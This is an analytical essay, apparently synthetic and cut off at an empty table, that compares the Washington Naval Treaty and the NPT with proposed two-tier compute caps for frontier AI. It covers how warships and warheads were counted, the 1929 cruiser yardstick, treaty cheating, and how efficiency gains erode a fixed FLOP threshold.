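# Naval and nuclear two-tier treaties as precedents for frontier AI: where they fail to fit

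## The two treaties and the two-tier proposal for AI

A two-tier regime is an international agreement that openly sets different limits for two classes of party. The upper tier may hold some dangerous capability, and the lower tier accepts a cap below it. The two main examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which divides its members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. In recent years several writers have proposed a similar regime for artificial intelligence (AI), in which a single international laboratory would build the most advanced systems and every national developer would stay below a capability limit. Supporters and critics both cite the older treaties, but they disagree about how much anyone can learn from them.

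### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States and Japan came out of the First World War with large naval building programmes still running, and Britain had to try to match them. Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) describes a race that strained the finances of all three countries and that the public, above all in America, wanted to end. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a specific plan. The powers would build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most heavily gunned vessels of the day) for ten years and would scrap those under construction. The American, British and Japanese fleets would settle at a ratio of 10:10:6. France and Italy also joined, because Britain did not want to be the only European navy under a limit.

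The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. The ceilings and retained ships below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The scrapping figures come from the ship-by-ship tables in the official British edition, which Britain's foreign ministry still publishes (FCDO, 1924).

| Party | Final ceiling (tons) | Share of US ceiling | Ships kept at first (listed tonnage) | Ships to scrap at once |
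|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 18 (500,650) | 15 old, 13 under construction |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 22 (580,450) | 20 old, 4 building or projected |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 10 (301,320) | 10 old, 6 under construction, 8 not yet laid down |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 10 (221,170) | none |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 10 (182,800) | none |

A "ton" here means a ton of standard displacement, roughly a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel. The fleets would reach their ceilings by about 1942, as new ships replaced old ones on a fixed timetable. In the meantime, Britain, France and Italy all held more than their final allowance. France and Italy had no ships to destroy in 1922 because their fleets did not exceed the prescribed ratio, as the New Zealand delegate John Salmond told his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922).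 He also had to report that the battlecruiser *New Zealand*, which the Dominion had paid for, was on the British list of ships to be destroyed.

The delegates defined scrapping precisely. A navy could sink a ship, break it up, or keep it as a gunnery target. It had six months to remove the guns, ammunition and fire control, and eighteen to finish scrapping the ship. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), puts the tonnage finally given up at 771,000 for the United States, which had proposed the deal, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The one large exception was that each power could turn two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, both on the scrap list, went to sea as carriers in 1927.

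Strictly, the regime had three levels. The United States and Britain formed the upper tier, Japan accepted three-fifths of their tonnage, and France and Italy accepted about a third. The upper tier's tonnage was also capped, and no signatory could build a capital ship over 35,000 tons or arm one with guns over 16 inches.

Japan's place below the top tier was the hard part of the negotiation. Its navy calculated that it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy had made a similar calculation, so the Americans held out for 60 percent. According to Nakatani, the Japanese delegate Admiral Kato Tomosaburo overrode his own officers for the sake of the budget and relations with Washington. In return, Japan gained Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on a list of Pacific islands.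 This made it much harder for an American fleet to operate near Japan. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, the US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022) instead say that Japan bitterly opposed the terms and signed because it could not persuade the others to change them. The two accounts may describe different members of the same delegation.

The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. By then the competition had already moved to types of ship on which the five powers had set no total limit in 1922, such as heavy cruisers and submarines. They tried to close that gap in the 1930 London treaty, in which Krepon says exceptions and escalator clauses flourished.

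### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT separates its tiers by a date, whereas Hughes had used a ratio. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it may build later. India exploded a device in 1974 but still could not join as a nuclear-weapon state. Changing the date would require an amendment, which needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

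The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out in a few short articles what each class of state owes the other.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states, which form the lower tier, promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear work on its territory. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in civil use. The article places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states, but it requires every party to put safeguards on its exports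 of fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs) and of the equipment for producing it.

The other two articles set out what the states without nuclear weapons got in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits those with the technology to share it, with particular regard to developing countries. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no numerical limits and no deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, accepted limits on their arsenals in separate treaties, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026.

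The two treaties draw their tiers differently. The Washington treaty capped even the strongest navies and let even the weakest keep ten battleships. The NPT allows the lower tier no nuclear weapons and sets no limit on how many the upper tier can have. Some governments objected to the NPT from the start. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the list that the IAEA printed at the time. Argentina, Brazil and India abstained, as did France, which already had the bomb and would have been in the upper tier.

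The NPT has nonetheless lasted far longer than the naval treaty. Its first term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### The proposal for AI

Developers build a modern AI model by training it. During training, a computer processes an enormous quantity of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. The learned numbers are called weights. Training is expensive, but the weights it produces are stored in a file that anyone who obtains it can copy like any other file. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the level of ability it refers to changes as models improve.

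Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives about 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of more than ten thousand times. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific assessment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls total compute a key determinant of what a model can do, and most proposals for an AI cap state it in FLOP because of that belief.

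Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the clearest outline of a two-tier regime for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.) Member states would jointly fund and staff one secure lab, the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, and would share the benefits of its work. Governments would make such training illegal everywhere else, and would enforce the ban by requiring cloud-computing companies, which rent out the machines most developers use, to refuse any run above the limit. Companies and countries could continue training models below it. *MAGIC* suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have to fall over time as developers learned to do more with less compute. It sets aside the question of whether governments would agree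 to the plan.

The idea is still under discussion. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for an international project, then sketches the most desirable form of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes the cap without the lab. It also bans training runs outright above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its notes cite the Washington treaty's table naming the ships to be scrapped. According to the same notes, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that pace they would need nearly two years to reach the proposed limit. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times the limit, and the largest runs of 2025 about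 a hundred times. A cap at this level would therefore take away something that developers already have, much as Hughes's plan did.

There is no agreement on how high the line should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The other four concentrate on verification, or how parties check on one another, and give no figure. The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, whereas the dispute at Washington over Japan's share was about whether it should be 60 or 70 percent.

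The joint-lab plan combines features of both treaties. Its lower tier would keep substantial computing power, as Japan kept a substantial fleet under the 1922 treaty. Its upper tier would have no limit on FLOP, just as the 1968 treaty sets no limit on the five nuclear powers' warheads. But the upper tier would be a lab, not a group of countries. Unlike any signatory of the two treaties, a government that accepted the cap at home would also own part of the lab above it.

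### The dispute over the comparison

Most of the argument so far has been about the nuclear precedent. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have held up the IAEA as a model. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) was an early reply. It argues that building a nuclear bomb requires special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, whereas AI is essentially software.

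Horowitz and Kahn (2025) developed the objection furthest in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They first argue that AI is more general-purpose than nuclear fission. Fission has one use of overwhelming political importance, the weapon, and its main civil use supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in nearly every trade, most of them commercial, and even much of its military use is in areas such as decision support. On this view, a regime built to stop a weapon would be applied to a technology used mostly for other purposes.

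The next issue is excludability, the economists' term for whether those who have a thing can keep others from getting it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that test. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which has a narrow supply chain. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and TSMC depends on machines made only by ASML in the Netherlands. Horowitz and Kahn think this will not last. Smugglers have already moved restricted chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up, and better methods let developers get more out of the chips they have. A trained model is also software, and companies often profit from spreading it.

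Their last point is that the strategic value of AI rises by degrees with its performance, as it does for aircraft carriers, machine guns or engines, so there is no obvious natural level at which to set a cap. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how others treat it.

This is a strong case against copying the NPT, but some parts of it count more than others against the two-tier idea. The point about continuous value hardly applies to the naval precedent. The value of battleships also varied with their number, size and guns, and the delegates of 1922 dealt with that by bargaining over tonnage instead of a ban. Shipbuilding had no equivalent of plutonium either. Horowitz and Kahn also allow for an exception, since a breakthrough to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might give its creator a lasting lead and so make AI binary, though they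 call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The joint lab is meant to deal with that prospect, so readers who take it seriously will give Horowitz and Kahn's third argument much less weight.

The other side has a partial answer on excludability. Sastry and colleagues, the leading advocates of governing AI through its hardware, argue that chips are physical and come from few suppliers, so governments can control them in a way they cannot control data and algorithms. They also concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

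That exchange is one of many covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), political scientist Sophia Hatz's review of 43 studies. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list but argues that they don't make the comparison useless, because scholars mostly don't use it as a template. Some borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues rework the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter each other from racing to superintelligence. Some look for warnings, and a difference can help them by showing that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software. Others use nuclear history to widen the range of options. Statesmen once seriously discussed giving all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar idea for AI is at least conceivable.

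Hatz's sample is biased towards authors who find the analogy useful, because her review included only studies that drew on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. The 43 studies are good evidence of how people use the analogy, but much weaker evidence that the policies they recommend would work. Hatz also says that drawing concepts, warnings and options from nuclear history requires less similarity than transferring a policy directly. A two-tier treaty for AI, with a cap, a privileged upper tier and inspectors, is close to a direct transfer, so it needs closer similarity than her defence of the analogy requires.

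Whether such a treaty could work depends on how AI differs from warships and nuclear weapons. Four differences weaken the comparison most. Each has a historical case in which a similar problem arose, and a comparable case from AI.

One difference is that AI capability does not come in units, as ships and warheads do. But counting ships and warheads also required many artificial rules, which can be compared with a compute cap in FLOP. Another difference is that software can be copied. Bomb designs could be copied too, and their spread offers a test of how much it matters when a rival obtains the knowledge, or the model itself. A third is that the upper tier would be a laboratory rather than a group of states. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar, an international authority with a monopoly over dangerous atomic work, and that plan can be compared with current designs for a joint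 AI lab.

The remaining difference is that nobody can reliably tell civil AI from military AI. Armed forces now use general-purpose models built for civilian customers. Governments had the same difficulty telling civil from military aircraft between 1919 and 1934. In July 1922, Salmond regretted that the conference had found no way to limit aircraft, and warned that their growing power made the future of the newly limited fleets uncertain.

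## Counting warships and warheads

The negotiators who set limits on warships and warheads wanted to limit fighting strength, which a simple count did not capture and nobody knew how to measure. They instead limited a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability a treaty is about, and then spent years arguing over how to measure the proxy.

### What a ton meant

A limit on the number of battleships would have treated very different ships as equals. The American ships on the 1922 list ranged from the *Delaware* at 20,000 tons to the *Maryland* at 32,600. So the delegates capped displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. But this weight changes a great deal as a ship burns fuel and uses up stores, and each navy had its own convention about what to include.

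The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, a compromise that included the crew, ammunition, food, drinking water and wartime stores but left out fuel and reserve boiler water. The obvious alternative was to weigh every ship with some fixed fraction of its fuel, water and ammunition on board. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains why the Americans objected. Their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean, so counting fuel would have left them less weight for guns and armour under the same limit. No warship ever went to sea at its standard displacement, but every navy could calculate the figure in the same way, and it didn't disadvantage the long-range navies too badly.

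Only new ships had to be measured by the standard method. Under the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, ships already afloat kept the tonnages that their own navies had given them. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), a lecture by the historian William Braisted, describes one result. In 1927 British delegates revealed that they had listed their battle fleet in "legend" tons, an older British measure, and that it came to about 604,000 standard tons. The treaty lists had put it at 580,450 tons, falling to 558,950 once two new ships had replaced four old ones. The Americans thought they had agreed to a 5:5:3 ratio of British, American and Japanese tonnage, but the true ratio was closer to 6:5:3. Seven years after the treaty was signed, people in Britain still disagreed about whether the standard method raised or lowered the tonnage of older ships.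 Hansard (1929) records that in March 1929 the MP Sir Cyril Cobb assumed, in a Commons question, that it would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships.

The five powers appointed no inspectors. Each government told the others a new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draft (how deep the hull sat in the water) when it laid the keel and again when it finished the ship. Rival naval architects could use the dimensions to estimate the ship's weight themselves.

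A cap on total tonnage would also have let a navy put its whole allowance into a few very large ships, so the delegates limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Britain nevertheless kept the *Hood*, which already weighed 41,200 tons. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage totals of 135,000 each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan, and each carrier was normally limited to 27,000 tons. The delegates also allowed a carrier no more than ten guns over 6 inches and none over 8, because a navy might otherwise have built a battleship with a flight deck and classed it as a carrier.

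Even so, the 1922 definition of a carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the total. Japan laid down one, the *Ryujo*, in 1929. The next year the naval powers changed the definition to cover carriers of any size.

### The cruisers

Every other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. Most of the important ships in this range were cruisers, fast vessels that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Hughes had wanted to limit their total tonnage too. But Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the argument grew so heated that the delegates dropped the idea of a total. They based the limit for a single ship on Britain's existing *Hawkins* class.

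Navies soon treated this maximum as the normal size. Braisted reports that by 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and Japan had eight under construction or planned. Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, collects naval historians' verdicts in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022). Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference had ensured that one important class of ship became substantially larger and more heavily armed. Sadao Asada found that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for the battleships it could not have. Pen & Sword's description of its book *Warships After London* makes a similar point about France and Japan, which also turned to long-range submarines.

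Some of this building would have happened without the treaty, since Britain already wanted many cruisers. The ships' sizes are better evidence of the treaty's effect, because it's hard to see why several navies with different needs would all have settled on 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without a common limit. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, told his own delegation in 1930 that the heavy cruiser was "an artificial type", with too little protection because the navy had insisted on speed and 8-inch guns within the weight limit. But countries don't automatically build whatever a treaty leaves unlimited. Congress had authorised eight of these ships in 1924, and by 1927 the United States had laid down only two.

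Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva in the summer of 1927 to close the gap. The Americans proposed cruiser totals of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. They wanted to use their share for large ships, because they had few overseas bases and needed long range. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted many small cruisers and a strict limit on large ones. Admiral Hilary Jones, a member of the American delegation, calculated that the British claim for 70 to 75 cruisers came to about 600,000 tons.

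The Americans raised their offer to 400,000, but their chief delegate, Hugh Gibson, wrote in a letter two years later that the delegation had never managed to fit Britain's minimum demands into that figure. At one point Gibson threatened to walk out unless a British delegate, Lord Cecil, stopped abusing Jones. The conference broke up on 4 August, and by February 1929 Congress had brought the American programme to 33 cruisers, 23 of them heavy.

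### The yardstick

The British and American navies could not agree on a tonnage because they did not think a ton of one kind of cruiser was worth a ton of the other. In April 1929 Gibson told a League of Nations disarmament commission that President Herbert Hoover wanted a formula, soon known as the yardstick, to convert different kinds of cruisers into common units of fighting value. Britain could then have more ships and the United States stronger ones, and both could say they were equal. According to TIME, the commission adjourned without debating the formula, and neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it.

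The new British Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, was keener. Secretary of State Henry Stimson proposed in a telegram of 11 July (State Department, 1929) that the yardstick use displacement, guns and age. He thought speed and armour depended on these and needed no separate entry, and he did not expect "a mathematical nicety". The standard unit, set out in a second State Department telegram that month, would be a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Other cruisers would be discounted for age and for smaller guns.

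The size of the discounts was the hard part. Scott Price traces the navy's attempts to set them in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (1989). Hoover first asked Admiral Jones, who offered this formula:

E = D × A × G

E is the ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A a factor for age and G a factor for the calibre of its guns. A starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year, so a cruiser at the end of a twenty-year life keeps 60 percent of its value. G is 1 for an 8-inch gun, and Jones set it at 0.96 for a 6-inch gun. The two values are close because sailors could load the lighter gun by hand and fire it faster, and Jones considered it just as effective at normal battle ranges.

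The General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, disliked the whole idea. It said that if there had to be a formula, it should leave out the guns:

E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) / K

Here n is the ship's age in years and K comes from a table the Board drew up. According to Braisted, the Board thought a twenty-year-old cruiser kept half its value, and a K of 972 gives that result. With that K, a ship loses value slowly at first and faster later, whereas Jones's formula takes off the same amount every year.

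The illustrative figures below apply both formulas to some typical ships, with K fixed at 972 and new ships given full value for age.

| Cruiser | Value by Jones's formula | Value by the Board's formula |
|---|---|---|
| New, 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New, 7,000 tons, 6-inch guns | 6,720 | 7,000 |
| 10 years old, 7,000 tons, 6-inch guns | 5,376 | 6,021 |
| 20 years old, 7,000 tons, 6-inch guns | 4,032 | 3,500 |

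For the ten-year-old ship, for example, Jones's formula gives 7,000 × 0.80 × 0.96 = 5,376. Suppose one navy has fifteen new heavy cruisers, worth 150,000 units. To match them, a rival would need 28 of the ten-year-old light cruisers by Jones's formula and 25 by the Board's. If the light cruisers were twenty years old, it would need 37 by Jones's formula and 43 by the Board's. Both formulas came from the same navy. A small change in the weights could shift the answer by several ships. If Jones had valued the 6-inch gun at 0.80, for instance, the rival would need 33 or 34 of the ten-year-old ships instead of 28.

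The Board's main complaint was that the factors for age and guns were subjective. Anyone could check a ship's tonnage and age, but the factors depended on values someone had chosen. The Board also thought that adding up ships was wrong in principle, because a navy's strength depends on the tasks it has to perform. Britain had many more bases than the United States and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers, and no formula for warships would count either. Price adds that the yardstick ignored speed and armour, which Stimson had dismissed. Neither side could easily have negotiated over the weights, because the Americans kept theirs secret from the British.

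By September MacDonald had come down to fifty cruisers, fifteen of them heavy, totaling 339,000 tons. The Americans now had to decide what fleet would equal that. The Board wanted 21 heavy cruisers, the navy's ten existing *Omaha*-class light cruisers and some new light ones. On 11 September Hoover called its members to the White House and pointed out that they had not used the yardstick. He had the Board's secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley, apply it on the spot. Using only displacement and age, Ghormley got 21 heavy cruisers, the ten old light ones and five new ones. Including guns reduced the number of new ships to four and a half. Hoover asked whether 21, 10 and 4 was the correct result, and the officers said yes.

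That afternoon the Secretary of the Navy brought them a telegram for London in which Stimson had written that the Board accepted those numbers as parity. The officers objected that they had only confirmed the President's arithmetic and had never accepted that the formula measured equality. The argument lasted until after eight, when they settled for five new light cruisers. Stimson later recalled that Jones had at one point dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

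The formula had still given two governments that both wanted a deal a respectable reason to accept unequal fleets. In September, The Spectator described the bargain as an exchange in which Britain let the Americans have the stronger cruisers and they let Britain have more tonnage. By then the two sides were only three heavy cruisers apart, 21 against 18. A better formula would not have closed that gap, because MacDonald was also thinking about Japan. Earlier, when the Americans were asking for 23, he had calculated that Japan would be entitled to 16, one more than Britain.

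### What the London Treaty limited

The delegates who met in London in January 1930 divided cruisers into two classes by gun size and gave each navy a tonnage limit for each class, instead of adopting the yardstick. The table's figures come from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, except for the totals in the last row.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
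|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches), number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (guns up to 6.1 inches), tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The Americans gave way on the three disputed ships. In return, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. This option set the treaty's only exchange rate between the two classes. Since a heavy cruiser weighed 10,000 tons, a ton of light cruiser was worth about 0.66 of a ton of heavy cruiser, whereas under Jones's gun factor it would have been worth 0.96.

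Simple arithmetic seems to explain the odd figure. If the United States made all three swaps, it would match Britain in both heavy cruisers, at fifteen, and total cruiser tonnage, at 339,000 tons. After a year of trying to measure fighting value, the negotiators had apparently gone back to weight, starting from equal tonnage and working backwards to the figure.

Japan got better terms than it had in 1922. It was allowed 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. France and Italy stayed out of this part of the treaty, so the United States, Britain and Japan added a clause that let any of them exceed its limits if shipbuilding by an outside country threatened its security. The other two could then build in proportion.

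The new limits also had gaps. They capped the guns of a light cruiser but still allowed it to be as large as 10,000 tons. Naval Gazing (2019) links the American *Brooklyn* class to this rule. Japan built the *Mogami* class, four large light cruisers with mountings that could also take 8-inch guns, and fitted the bigger guns at the end of the 1930s, when the treaties no longer applied.

### Ships heavier than declared

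The *Mogami* class also exceeded the tonnage limits. Naval Gazing's post on the Washington treaty calls these ships probably the worst violators and describes Japanese cheating in general as extensive. The author thinks a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent by reporting a false draft, but that beyond this the ship's size would have made the cheating increasingly obvious to foreign observers.

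The United States also had two overweight carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. It could not make good carriers out of them within the 33,000 tons the treaty allowed for converted battlecruisers. A separate clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships, and the Americans decided that it also covered the new carriers. For almost their whole careers, the navy listed them at 33,000 tons, with a note, though they displaced 36,000.

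Designers also exploited the definition of standard displacement. Some warships had compartments along the hull that the crew filled with liquid to absorb the force of a torpedo. If the navy kept those compartments dry most of the time, it could leave the liquid out of the official weight.

The limits still had some value. Cheating on a ship's weight by 10 or even 30 percent matters in a battle between two cruisers, but a government could not hide an extra battleship that way. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023) mentions Japan's attempts to conceal its battleship building, but dates them to the late 1930s, after Japan had left the treaties. While the limits were in force, the number of large ships was much harder to falsify than their weight.

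### Launchers and warheads

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with long-range nuclear weapons. They cared about warheads, but a warhead is small and hidden under a missile's nose cone. Satellites could see the silos and submarines that launched the missiles. The first agreement on such weapons, the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, therefore froze the number of missile launchers and did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries went on to fit several warheads to a single missile, so the number of warheads grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limit. An American Minuteman III could carry three warheads, and the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten.

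The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads, but mostly counted them by a rule. Every missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, whatever was on board. The rules for bombers were more generous. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. An American bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles normally counted as ten, though it could carry up to twenty.

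New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, came closer to a true count. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the actual number on each missile. But each heavy bomber still counted as one warhead, so fifty bombers that could each carry sixteen nuclear weapons added 50 to the total, not 800. The negotiators chose this rule because neither country normally kept its bombers loaded. Counting the weapons on board would usually have given zero, while counting what the bombers could carry would have included weapons in storage.

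In 1972 the two governments relied on satellites and other remote monitoring to check compliance. American and Russian inspectors began to check the warheads on each other's long-range missiles only in the mid-1990s, under START, more than twenty years after the first limits. Under New START each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end, which the host covered to hide their design.

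That system has now ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and by 2023 Russia was refusing to allow them, Maurer and Maurer report. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. It blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American fears that the permitted arsenal was too small now that China was expanding its own. It also doubts that the old model of two-country treaties can be adapted to three large nuclear powers. No treaty now limits American or Russian long-range nuclear forces or gives either side the right to inspect the other's.

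Costlow suggests that New START's cap on long-range weapons may also have encouraged Russia to put its effort into intermediate-range missiles, which another treaty banned, and short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty limited. The timing makes the claim about intermediate-range missiles doubtful, because the US government believes that Russia began work on the banned missile by the mid-2000s, several years before New START. The growth in warheads after 1972 is a better example of competition shifting under a treaty, although the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads before it signed SALT I. The agreement stopped the competition in launchers but allowed the one in warheads, already under way, to continue.

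Tons and launchers were both poor measures of military strength. Governments accepted them because each side could estimate the other's total without agreeing on what a gun or a year of age was worth. The yardstick was meant to be a better measure, but it failed because governments could not agree on those values. The crude measure did not cause the naval limits to collapse. When Japan gave notice in 1934, it objected to its inferior ratio, not to the definition of a ton. The crude limits were weak because they left out the total number of cruisers after 1922 and the number of warheads on a missile after 1972. Negotiators eventually limited both, but this took eight years for cruisers and nearly twenty for warheads, and by then the rivals had already built the weapons.

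## Counting AI by training compute

Most plans to cap AI would count training compute, much as the naval powers counted tons. A common rule of thumb for the compute in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

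A developer chooses both numbers in advance, so a regulator can apply a limit before training starts. An outsider can also calculate the most compute a site could have used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which together use a conspicuous amount of electricity. A test of ability has neither advantage, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it.

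### The limits so far

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and required developers of models above the threshold to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the 10²⁶ threshold in a law it passed that autumn.

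These thresholds only trigger duties. If a harmless model crosses one, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. A two-tier treaty would use the same number to determine who may build what, so setting it in the wrong place would do much more harm.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses compute in this stricter way. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and the treaty's authorities would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's researchers say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because they think one set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

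Governments would have to find the chips before they could enforce the limit. Under the MIRI draft, intelligence and police agencies would search for them using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and then gather them into monitored sites. New chips would be easier to follow because few companies make them. Monitors at each site would first check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

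### How a fixed cap drifts

A FLOP buys more capability every year, as developers find better methods and better data. Call the yearly improvement g, so that with g = 3 a developer needs a third as much compute each year for the same result. A cap of C, left alone for t years, then allows a model that would have taken

C × g^t

when the treaty began. To keep the permitted capability where it was, the parties would have to lower the cap to

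C / g^t

Nobody knows g precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier ones they matched using less compute. It finds values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60, by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

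The table applies these values to MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with 3 added as a moderate guess.

| g | What the cap is worth after 3 years (FLOP at the original efficiency) | Cap needed after 3 years to hold capability constant | Years until efficiency has risen a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
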